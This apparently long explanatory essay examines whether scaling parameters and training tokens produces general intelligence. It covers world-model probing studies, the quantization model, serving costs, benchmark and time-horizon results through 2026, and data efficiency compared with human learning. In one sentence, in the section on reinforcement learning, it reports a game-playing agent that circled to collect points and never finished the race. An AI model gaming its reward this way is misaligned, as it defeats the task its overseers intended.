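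The best-known case of a network learning what produced its data involves the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and his colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves without telling it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained small programs, called probes, to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, and the probes were right about 98 percent of the time. When the team changed a square in this internal board, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, so the network was using the board to predict moves. In 2024, however, other researchers reported that the network worked out the state of the board with many separate rules, each covering a small area.

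The New York taxi study seemed to show the opposite. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for journeys through Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The transformers predicted legal turns nearly 100 percent of the time, but that is weak evidence that they had learned a good map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a version of Connect Four whose columns are 1,000 spaces high. Columns are rarely full, so a program that picks them at random, without any information about the board, would make a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

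They therefore checked whether a model made the same predictions after two different routes to the same intersection, and different predictions after routes to different intersections. The models often failed. Maps reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist, and the models gave much worse directions when forced to take detours.

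Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) disagree about the map in *World Modeling in Transformers*, a later study of the same work. They examined a model trained on random walks through the city and could identify 99.6 percent of the intersections from its internal activity with at least 90 percent accuracy. In one test, they changed the model's internal position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn on at least one journey was one that led from that intersection to the destination. They also activated the signal for one intersection, gave the model a turn, and measured which other signal grew most. It was the signal for the correct next intersection for 76.6 percent of streets, and the correct one was among the top five for 93.3 percent.

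Beckmann and colleagues conclude that the model has learned a good map but sometimes fails to track its position. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its internal space, so their signals interfere. Training journeys started about 9 moves from the destination, while test journeys typically started 32 moves away. On long journeys, the signal for the true position could become weaker than the signal for another intersection. Strengthening the true signal or removing the interference made illegal turns much less likely.

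Beckmann and colleagues intervened on the model's internal activity, which gives better evidence about its map than reconstructing streets from its mistakes. But their evidence comes mainly from one model, which still made an illegal turn on 8.5 percent of long journeys and 25.6 percent of journeys with forced detours.

The model also used similar signals for intersections with the same legal turns, so confusing two of them often did no harm to the next prediction. Training had taught it to tell places apart mainly where a mistake would raise the loss.

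In some tasks, learning the process that generates the data does not lower the loss. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and three colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted their orbits very accurately. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The model's predictions were poor, and a program that searched for a formula to fit them found nonsensical laws that differed between groups of solar systems.

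Predicting an orbit does not require Newton's law. A planet follows an ellipse, so a model can extend the curve from the earlier points, as astronomers could do from Kepler's work decades before Newton explained it. Newton's law becomes necessary for other problems, such as tides or the path of a rocket. More orbits of the same kind would give training no reason to prefer the law, though a wider range of problems might. (The model may also have represented forces in some form that the further training failed to bring out, much as the taxi model's mistakes concealed a good map.)

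Reinforcement learning rules out some shortcuts, because a proof that merely sounds right will fail a proper check, but it also creates new ones. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which a program learning a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

### Why rare reasoning may come last

In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model, a theory that connects this to the scaling law. They assume that a network learns many separate skills, each of which it either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first.

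1. Suppose the share of tokens that require the k-th most useful skill is proportional to 1/k^(α+1).
2. A network with the n most useful skills still does badly on the tokens that require any of the others. Adding up their shares gives a total roughly proportional to 1/n^α.
3. If the number of skills a network can hold is proportional to its number of parameters N, the avoidable loss is proportional to 1/N^α, which is the parameter penalty in the scaling law.

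The loss can therefore fall smoothly even if the network acquires each skill suddenly. Michaud and colleagues compared language models of different sizes and found that the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at a particular size. On many other tokens it fell gradually, perhaps because several skills help predict them.

The theory implies that learning rare skills from ordinary text takes a great deal of compute. For example, developers might want a model to learn a skill that text requires 1,000 times less often than the rarest skill it has now. If α = 0.34, the model would have to learn about 170 times as many skills, and so would need about 170 times the parameters. It would also need 1,000 times the text for the new skill to appear as often as the old one did. Together, these increases would take about 170,000 times the compute.

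The theory also predicts how fast more data should lower the loss. For α = 0.34, the data exponent should be 0.34/1.34 ≈ 0.25, which is close to the 0.28 in the original Chinchilla fit but well below the 0.37 in the corrected one.

A believer in scale could reply that general reasoning is often useful. A particular deduction in chemistry may hardly ever come up, but a method of deduction that also worked in law, programming and detective stories would be useful far more often, so a network would learn it much sooner. This reply depends on whether networks learn one method for all these subjects, and the arithmetic experiment suggests that they may learn many narrow ones instead.

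Developers can also make examples of a rare skill more common in the training data. If a kind of proof makes up one token in 10 million on the web and they raise its share to one in 10,000, the model needs only a thousandth as much text to train on the same number of proof tokens. But a model that gets better at proofs this way has improved because its developers chose to train it on more of them, rather than because reasoning was the best way to predict ordinary text.

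### The cost of serving a model

The compute-optimal rule leaves out the cost of running the finished model, which grows with the model's size. In 2023 Nikhil Sardana and colleagues at the AI company MosaicML added this cost to the calculation. If training takes 6ND operations, and each token that the finished model reads or writes takes about 2N, the total is

6ND + 2NT

where T is the number of tokens the model handles for its users. They concluded that a developer expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text than the rule recommends.

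The refitted scaling law shows how much this can save. A model half the size of Chinchilla could reach the same loss with 2.8 times as much text:

| | Chinchilla | Half-size model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 35 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 3.9 trillion |
| Operations to train | 5.9 × 10²³ | 8.2 × 10²³ |
| Operations per token served | 140 billion | 70 billion |

The smaller model takes 40 percent more compute to train but half as much to run. It makes up the difference after serving about 3.4 trillion tokens, which takes just over a month with 10 million users each using 10,000 tokens a day. But by the same formula, no model with fewer than about 12 billion parameters could match Chinchilla, however much text it trained on.

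Sparse models also reduce computation. DeepSeek-V3 uses about an eighteenth of its parameters on each token, so it needs roughly an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a dense model the same size, but all its parameters must still fit in memory.

Serving cost is probably the nearest equivalent of the energy an animal's brain uses. It continues for as long as the model is in use, it grows with the model's size, and a larger model has to be useful enough to justify it. OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5, a very large and expensive model, to outside programmers within months of its release. This cost affects how large a network developers build, much as natural selection acts on brain size, but it has no direct effect on what gradient descent teaches the network.

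The comparison with brains fails in other ways too. A brain uses energy even when it is idle, whereas much of the cost of running a model comes from use, and customers may pay for that use. A company can send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. It can also train a small model on a large one's answers and then stop running the large one, while no animal can move what it has learned into a brain that uses less energy.

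Pressure to keep models small can discourage some shortcuts, because a small model trained on a great deal of text has little room to memorise and has to rely on patterns that apply widely. If Michaud's theory is right, such a model also has room for fewer skills and will lack those seldom needed to predict text. Developers can partly make up for this by letting the model write out more of its working. The half-size model uses 70 billion operations per token, so it can write twice as many tokens as Chinchilla for the same amount of arithmetic.

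## What larger models and more tokens have achieved

People who say "scaling works" may mean that the loss falls as the formula predicts, that a lower loss makes a model better at tasks, or that this performance amounts to general intelligence. Both sides of the debate often treat evidence for one of these claims as if it settled the others.

### How far the loss has followed the curve

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found trends in the loss that held over more than seven orders of magnitude of compute. GPT-3 stayed close to the trend for about two more, and OpenAI later forecast GPT-4's final loss from much smaller runs. The smallest runs in the 2020 study used about 10¹³ operations and GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵, so the loss has fallen smoothly over roughly twelve orders of magnitude, though not along a single curve, because OpenAI changed its training text and model designs.

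Outsiders know much less about what happened after GPT-4, because the leading companies rarely publish their losses. OpenAI made a partial exception in November 2026, when, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*, it showed how the perplexity of its pre-training had improved over time and proposed that the industry use this measure to pace AI development. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per token, so a loss of 3 bits per token is a perplexity of 2³ = 8.

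Falling perplexity shows that prediction is still improving, but the improvement comes from better algorithms and cleaner text as well as from larger models and more tokens. Toby Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Training compute also grows fourfold each year, so the combined effect is equivalent to a twelvefold yearly increase in compute, of which only the fourfold part comes from larger runs.

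### Why Ord calls the returns poor

Ord accepts the curves and calls them "poor but predictable scaling". In the 2020 study, the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. If only text or only parameters are scarce, halving the loss takes about 2,000 times the text (2¹¹) or 8,000 times the parameters (2¹³). This is hard to see in the published graphs because the compute axis covers many orders of magnitude and the loss axis only about half of one. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times the compute of the model before, and Ord observes that in any other field people would expect such an increase in resources to produce a visible improvement.

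The million is correct for the total loss, but much of that loss is unavoidable. With the refitted constants, the formula predicts a loss of 1.96 for Chinchilla, and 1.82 of that is the floor that even a perfect predictor would reach. No amount of compute could halve the total. The avoidable part is only 0.14, and it shrinks roughly as compute to the power −0.18, so halving it takes about 47 times the compute. Ord notes that the Chinchilla curve bends away from a straight line and takes this as a sign of even worse returns, but a floor would produce the same bend. The returns still diminish, though far less steeply than the million suggests. (The floor is itself an estimate, and the original constants put it at 1.69.)

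A small fall in loss can also bring a large gain in ability. Suppose a job takes 50 steps and one wrong step ruins it. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 95 to 99 percent lowers its loss by only 0.06 bits per step, but raises the share of such jobs it finishes from 8 percent (0.95⁵⁰) to 61 percent (0.99⁵⁰).

Ord himself gives an economic version of this reply. Customers may pay far more for a slightly better model, so revenue could grow faster than the cost of training. A developer could then use the profits from each model to train the next, until electricity, chips or text ran out. He thinks Sutskever and Amodei found the scaling laws so exciting because a big company could still afford a training run thousands of times larger than any before it. He adds that the inefficiency of scaling leaves room for a much better method, and that the human mind shows one is possible.

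### Predicting performance from loss

The 50-step job also shows why abilities are hard to forecast. At 90 percent accuracy per step, a model finishes only one job in 200. Tests of a series of improving models would show almost no progress and then a sudden jump, even if accuracy per step rose steadily.

OpenAI had mixed results predicting GPT-4's performance from smaller models. It successfully predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But larger models had been doing steadily worse on a test called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of whether it paid off. GPT-4 reversed that trend and got nearly everything right.

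In 2025 Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho examined how performance on 46 tasks changed as the loss fell. It improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others it jumped suddenly, got worse, stayed flat or varied too much to show a trend. Measuring the loss on different text could also change which training data looked better.

Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple had more success that December predicting accuracy on common tests directly from training compute, with the number of tokens per parameter fixed. Their method did better than the usual one, which predicts the loss first and then converts it to accuracy. Their largest models had 17 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the method would work for the leading models of 2026.

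More pre-training tokens can make the finished model worse. In 2025, Jacob Springer and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After both were tuned to follow instructions in the usual way, the version with more pre-training scored over 2 percent lower on several standard tests. They argue that long pre-training makes a model's parameters more sensitive, so later changes do more damage. This is a particular concern for developers who train small models far past the compute-optimal point.

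Models with a much lower loss have nearly always been more useful, as the progression from GPT-2 to GPT-4 shows. But the evidence does not support forecasts that a model will have a particular ability at a particular loss, and predicting human-level intelligence requires such forecasts.

### GPT-4.5 as a test of larger pre-training

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model. Andrej Karpathy put its pre-training compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's. OpenAI tuned it to follow instructions but did not train it to reason at length before answering, so it comes closest to a public test of larger pre-training alone. The table gives OpenAI's own results, in percent, for GPT-4.5, the earlier GPT-4o, and o3-mini, a small model trained to reason.

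| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| Exam questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |

GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o in every row, with four times the score in mathematics. It also scored far higher than o3-mini on factual knowledge, but o3-mini was much better at mathematics and fixing software, and much cheaper. OpenAI charged developers 75 dollars per million input tokens and 150 dollars per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. In April it announced that it would end developers' access to the model that July, and recommended the cheaper GPT-4.1 instead.

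Patel told Limitless that GPT-4.5 was evidence that pre-training was reaching a plateau. OpenAI's withdrawal of the model is better evidence that the improvement did not justify the cost of running such a large model, which could be true even if the loss had fallen exactly as predicted. OpenAI did not publish the loss, so outsiders cannot check whether it did. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of size either, because OpenAI had also changed its data and methods.

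GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI estimated that it probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI could gain more by spending on reinforcement learning than on another huge pre-training run. But GPT-5 did much better on reasoning tests. If the estimate is right, a larger pre-training run cannot explain the improvement.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) observed that developers had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, including GPT-5's, and had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, without a very large jump in ability. He judged that progress in 2025 was somewhat faster than before, but not much.

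### The record at the end of 2026

Progress since then has been fast on nearly every test that developers use to compare models.

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | under 5% (March 2025) | about 85% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
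| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Epoch AI's index combines results from many tests into a single scale. GPT-5 scored 150 on it, and the best score has since risen by 17 points. The units are arbitrary, so the index can rank models but can't measure how many times more capable one is than another.

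FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* reports that Astra scored 97.6 percent, missing about one problem in 40. Epoch AI corrected many of the problems in June 2026, so the two scores in the table come from different versions of the test.

Models have also moved beyond problems with known answers. *AI #196* reports that Anthropic's Claude, working with Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. It also reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Claude can't have memorised the proof, because nobody had written one before. But mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a program can check whether a proof is correct.

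OpenAI followed Astra with Astra 6.2 in November, and Google released Gemini Neon, so the table does not cover the newest models.

### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small turn-based games without giving it the rules or the goal. The model has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what to aim for and plan how to get there. The test is based on Chollet's definition of intelligence, so the score depends on how few actions the model needs.

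A program called a harness connects the model to the game. It sends the model what the screen shows, collects the model's next action and determines what the model can remember from earlier turns. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long histories to fit in the model's input. The table gives Astra's scores, in percent, at four levels of reasoning effort.

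| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The well-known scores of 62.7 and 99.9 were measured at maximum and high effort respectively, but the gap is nearly as wide at equal effort. Extra effort raises the score a great deal under the Standard harness but hardly at all under the other, probably because a model without its earlier reasoning has to redo much of it every turn. Under the Standard harness, more effort also lowered the cost, from about $48,000 at medium to $26,000 at maximum, because Astra needed fewer actions.

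OpenAI had already found the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that preserving reasoning and condensing the history tripled the model's scores. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so the higher score is a reasonable measure of what Astra can do as a complete system. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, because all the models face the same conditions. Astra had the same parameters and training for both scores.

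Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize also found that it summarised unfamiliar games as compact logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models only retrieve stored skills. But the action count begins at the start of the game, so it excludes any practice on similar games during training.

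OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of Astra that people might look back on it as the moment when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize pointed out that its games are closed and deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Real-world work is much less orderly.

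### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares them with people by the length of the tasks they can do. It times experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. A model usually succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this relationship, and the model's time horizon is the expert completion time at which the curve gives a 50 percent success rate. A horizon of 12 hours means that the model completes about half the tasks that take an expert 12 hours. The model may work much faster than the expert, and the horizon doesn't measure whether it could run unattended for 12 hours.

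A tenfold increase in time horizon represents more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes early progress look more impressive than it was, but it does not account for the growth since early 2025, when the leading models passed an hour.

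Estimates of the longest time horizons are very imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Cotra had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person rather than timing anyone. Cotra still concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

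In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and open-ended tasks that depend on judgement. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

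In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published that same month, Ramez Naam compared METR's trend with records of how AI companies use their own models. He calculated that the task lengths projected from benchmarks, at an 80 percent success rate, were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He thinks benchmarks mislead because their designers need tasks with clear right answers, while real work is messier. The two kinds of data are not fully comparable, since employees choose which tasks to give a model and may break a long project into short requests. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to interpret a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do any job that takes a person two days.

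By the end of 2026, leading models could do expert work in many fields where someone can easily check the answer. Their abilities were broader than those of any earlier AI system, and much broader than the sceptics of 2023 expected. The results on judgement show that their intelligence was not yet general, even if "intelligence" means only performing well on a wide range of tasks.

### What parameters and tokens can take credit for

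Researchers can attribute a few improvements to scale with some confidence. GPT-3 was much like GPT-2 in design but had more than a hundred times as many parameters and trained on far more text. Chinchilla beat Gopher mainly because it trained on more tokens. GPT-4.5's gain in factual knowledge probably also came from scale, since larger networks can store more facts.

Other improvements came without new parameters or new text. An unusually clear example is R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. DeepSeek trained the base version of DeepSeek-V3 further using only reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems that a program could check. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent, and it learned to write much longer chains of reasoning before answering.

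DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a base model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth as many as V3, and that model reached only 47 percent. The two base models had trained on different text, so size may not be the only reason for the lower score, but the result fits the idea that reinforcement learning works best on a model that is already capable. If so, nobody can divide the final score between pre-training and reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning raised the score from 15.6 percent but would have raised it less with a weaker base model.

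Longer reasoning makes it even harder to tell how much of a gain comes from larger models and more training tokens. OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, have no numbers on their compute axes, but each covers about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more reinforcement learning raised accuracy on AIME from about 33 to 66 percent, and letting the finished model think for longer raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. A developer can therefore get a much better score from the same parameters by using more compute on each answer.

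The early gains from reinforcement learning were also cheap because developers had been spending so little on it. Once they spend as much on it as on pre-training, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning spending multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. xAI's presentation of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached that point.

A rough calculation shows that average loss alone cannot explain the growth in time horizons. The horizon grew 206-fold, from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If each minute of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, and that risk is proportional to the avoidable loss, then the avoidable loss would have to fall by the same factor. Under the refitted scaling law, that would take about 7 trillion times GPT-4's compute, or more than 10³⁸ operations. The largest run with a published estimate used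 about 25 times GPT-4's compute. Either mistakes on these tasks fall much faster than the average loss, as would follow from Gwern's argument about the last bits, or methods other than pre-training produced most of the growth.

Epoch AI's findings suggest that methods other than adding parameters and training tokens contributed to recent progress. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures it examined, all three focused on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a coding test in which models have no external tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Transformer likewise credits reinforcement learning with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, while most of what models know still comes from pre-training.

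METR's investigation of Anthropic gives the most direct evidence about 2026, but outsiders can't verify it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that share very uncertain and warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check. These findings concern only the acceleration, so growing compute may still account for much of the underlying rate of progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked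 out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors.

The same data might contain evidence in favour of larger models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone would fit a single jump with the release of Mythos and no lasting acceleration, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that they also fit a jump with Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The post treats Mythos as the successor to Opus as Anthropic's largest family of models. If the jump came from additional parameters, it would be better evidence for the value of size than GPT-4.5 was. But Anthropic has not published the parameter counts, training tokens or compute for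 either family, and OpenAI has not published them for Astra. Without those numbers, the jump could equally have come from better data or more reinforcement learning.

Sceptics can reasonably argue that the closest public test of larger pre-training ended in the model's withdrawal, and that progress since then has been greatest on tasks whose answers a program can check. On this view, developers have trained models in one field at a time, and the scores seem to show general ability only because benchmark designers also prefer tasks with checkable answers. Sceptics would also expect the failures on METR's judgement tasks.

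Proponents of scaling can reply that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are also ways of using more compute. Amodei's "big blob of compute" hypothesis always included an objective that could keep scaling, and DeepSeek's result suggests that these methods depend on a large base model. This reply is a good defence of compute in general, but a weaker one of the original comparison with brains, in which intelligence comes from adding parameters and training tokens while the loss falls.

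A developer could test that narrower claim by pre-training several models of different sizes on the same kind of text, giving each the same reinforcement learning and the same reasoning time, and comparing them on tasks outside mathematics and programming. Only a few companies could afford to do this at the scale of 2026 models, and they have a commercial reason to keep the results secret.

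## Can larger models learn from as little data as people do?

Benchmark scores do not measure how much data a model needed to reach them. In a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel compared how much data models and people learn from. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while Patel estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

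### How large the gap is

Patel's figure for people is plausible, since 2,000 words an hour for 16 waking hours a day comes to 210 million words in 18 years. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times 200 million, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. Patel calls the gap "close to a million fold", which would take 200 trillion tokens. (A word is often more than one token, but this makes little difference to a gap of this size.)

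For language alone, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much and still do worse than people on many tests.

Some of the extra data goes toward learning about more subjects. Gwern observes in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that even a poor language model of 2024 knew about far more subjects than any one person. If a model learned as much as 1,000 people with different educations, a 50,000-fold gap in data would shrink to 50-fold per education.

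Patel's comparisons of single skills avoid this problem. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience count as training. People can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, but robots have not learned to do complex, open-ended work from millions of hours of demonstrations.

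Counting everything a child sees, hears and touches would narrow the gap. Patel's upper estimate for this input is hundreds of billions of tokens. If it is 200 billion, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens has had only 50 times as much data as a person. Patel replies that blind and deaf people miss much of this input but are just as intelligent as everyone else. Deaf people who rely on signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words.

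The reply shows that no single sense is essential, but people may still need rich sensory input of some kind, since a blind child still hears and touches and a deaf child still sees. Gwern also gives a less favourable account than Patel, saying that deaf and blind people often do much worse on language tasks even when their general reasoning is normal.

Gwern thinks that in some narrow comparisons, artificial networks learn about as efficiently as people or animals. Researchers have given models a grammar book for a language the models had never seen and tested their translations. Others have raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with that of networks. But a model that learns from a grammar book has already read a vast amount of text, so it is more like an educated adult than a newborn.

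Believers in scale can argue that people also come prepared, partly by evolution. Patel answers that this might justify the trillions of tokens in pre-training but cannot explain why a pre-trained model still needs so much data for each new skill. Developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill. In reinforcement learning with GRPO, a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student does a textbook problem once or twice.

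His answer counts against the idea that evolution gave people a stock of knowledge. If evolution instead gave people a better way of learning, they would learn every later skill more efficiently, and more pre-training would not close the gap in data efficiency unless it also improved how models learn.

### What infinitely many parameters would save

Larger networks do learn more from each token. By Patel's rough figures, the brain has about 20 times as many synapses as a leading model has parameters, so perhaps models only need to grow by another factor of 10 or 100. He uses the scaling law to argue that no increase in size would be enough. The derivation takes four steps:

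1. Start with a compute-optimal model. Raising N by 1 percent and lowering D by 1 percent leaves the compute unchanged. The parameter penalty falls by α percent of itself and the data penalty rises by β percent of itself. At the optimum these changes cancel, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
2. The parameter penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty, and the two together equal (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
3. With infinitely many parameters, the parameter penalty vanishes. The data penalty can then grow to (1 + β/α) times its old size before the loss gets any worse.
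4. The data penalty is proportional to 1/D^β, so the model can reach the same loss with less data by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, an infinitely large network would need about 8.5 times less data than a compute-optimal one to reach the same loss. With the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, it would need about 7.1 times less. It would thus need roughly 200 billion tokens to match Chinchilla, or roughly 1,000 times the number of words a person encounters in childhood.

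The factor applies only to compute-optimal models. LLaMA-3 8B was trained on far more text than the rule recommends for its size, and the refitted formula implies that an infinitely large network could match its loss with less than a hundredth of the data. That would still be 80 to 90 billion tokens, or at least 400 childhoods' worth of language. Patel's rough figures for a 2026 model are 5 trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. An infinitely large network would still need about a third of the data to match that model, because little of the model's loss comes from having too few parameters.

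All this depends on extending the formula far beyond the experiments used to fit it. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to one family of models, with at most about 16 billion parameters, that generally passed through their training data only once. In their refit, Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose unusually high losses they could not explain. By comparison, a brain that receives 200 million words has about 0.000002 words per synapse.

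The formula also assumes that the two penalties are independent, so cutting the training text from 400 million tokens to 100 million should raise the loss by the same amount in a small network as in a large one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters that trained repeatedly on limited text, and found that the loss rose more in larger networks. Adding parameters therefore helped less when text was scarce, which contradicts the formula's assumption but supports Patel's conclusion.

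A better objection is that people do not need to match a model's loss. They are worse than models at predicting the next token, yet they learn to drive and to argue from far less data. Patel's calculation shows how much data it takes to reach a given average loss, not how much a larger pre-trained model would need to learn a new skill. A modest fall in loss might go with a large improvement in in-context learning, which the formula does not measure.

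### Getting more from the same text

Developers can reuse text by training on it several times, but a network that sees the same passages too often starts to overfit, which means that its loss on new text rises as it memorises the old. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models on repeated text and added a term for this to the scaling law. Its simplest version is

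P × R × N/U

where U is the number of different tokens in the text, R is the number of extra passes, and P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the size of the network and shrinks as the text gets longer. Their more detailed formula makes each extra pass do more harm than the one before.

One test in the paper was limited to 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. Under the ordinary scaling law, the best choice was 700 million parameters and ten passes over the data. Under the paper's own law, it was 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger network did better, with a perplexity of 17.7 against 20.4. The paper also reports that using ten times the normal weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 percent.

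Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how well a model could do with limited text and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens, which happens to be Patel's figure for a childhood. With standard settings, a network of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. With up to 30 times the usual weight decay, larger networks kept improving, and the loss closely followed

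L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions. The exponent is three times the one in the original Chinchilla fit, so the parameter penalty disappears much faster as the network grows. But the network of 1.4 billion parameters was already within about 0.04 of the limit of 3.43, which left little for a larger one to gain.

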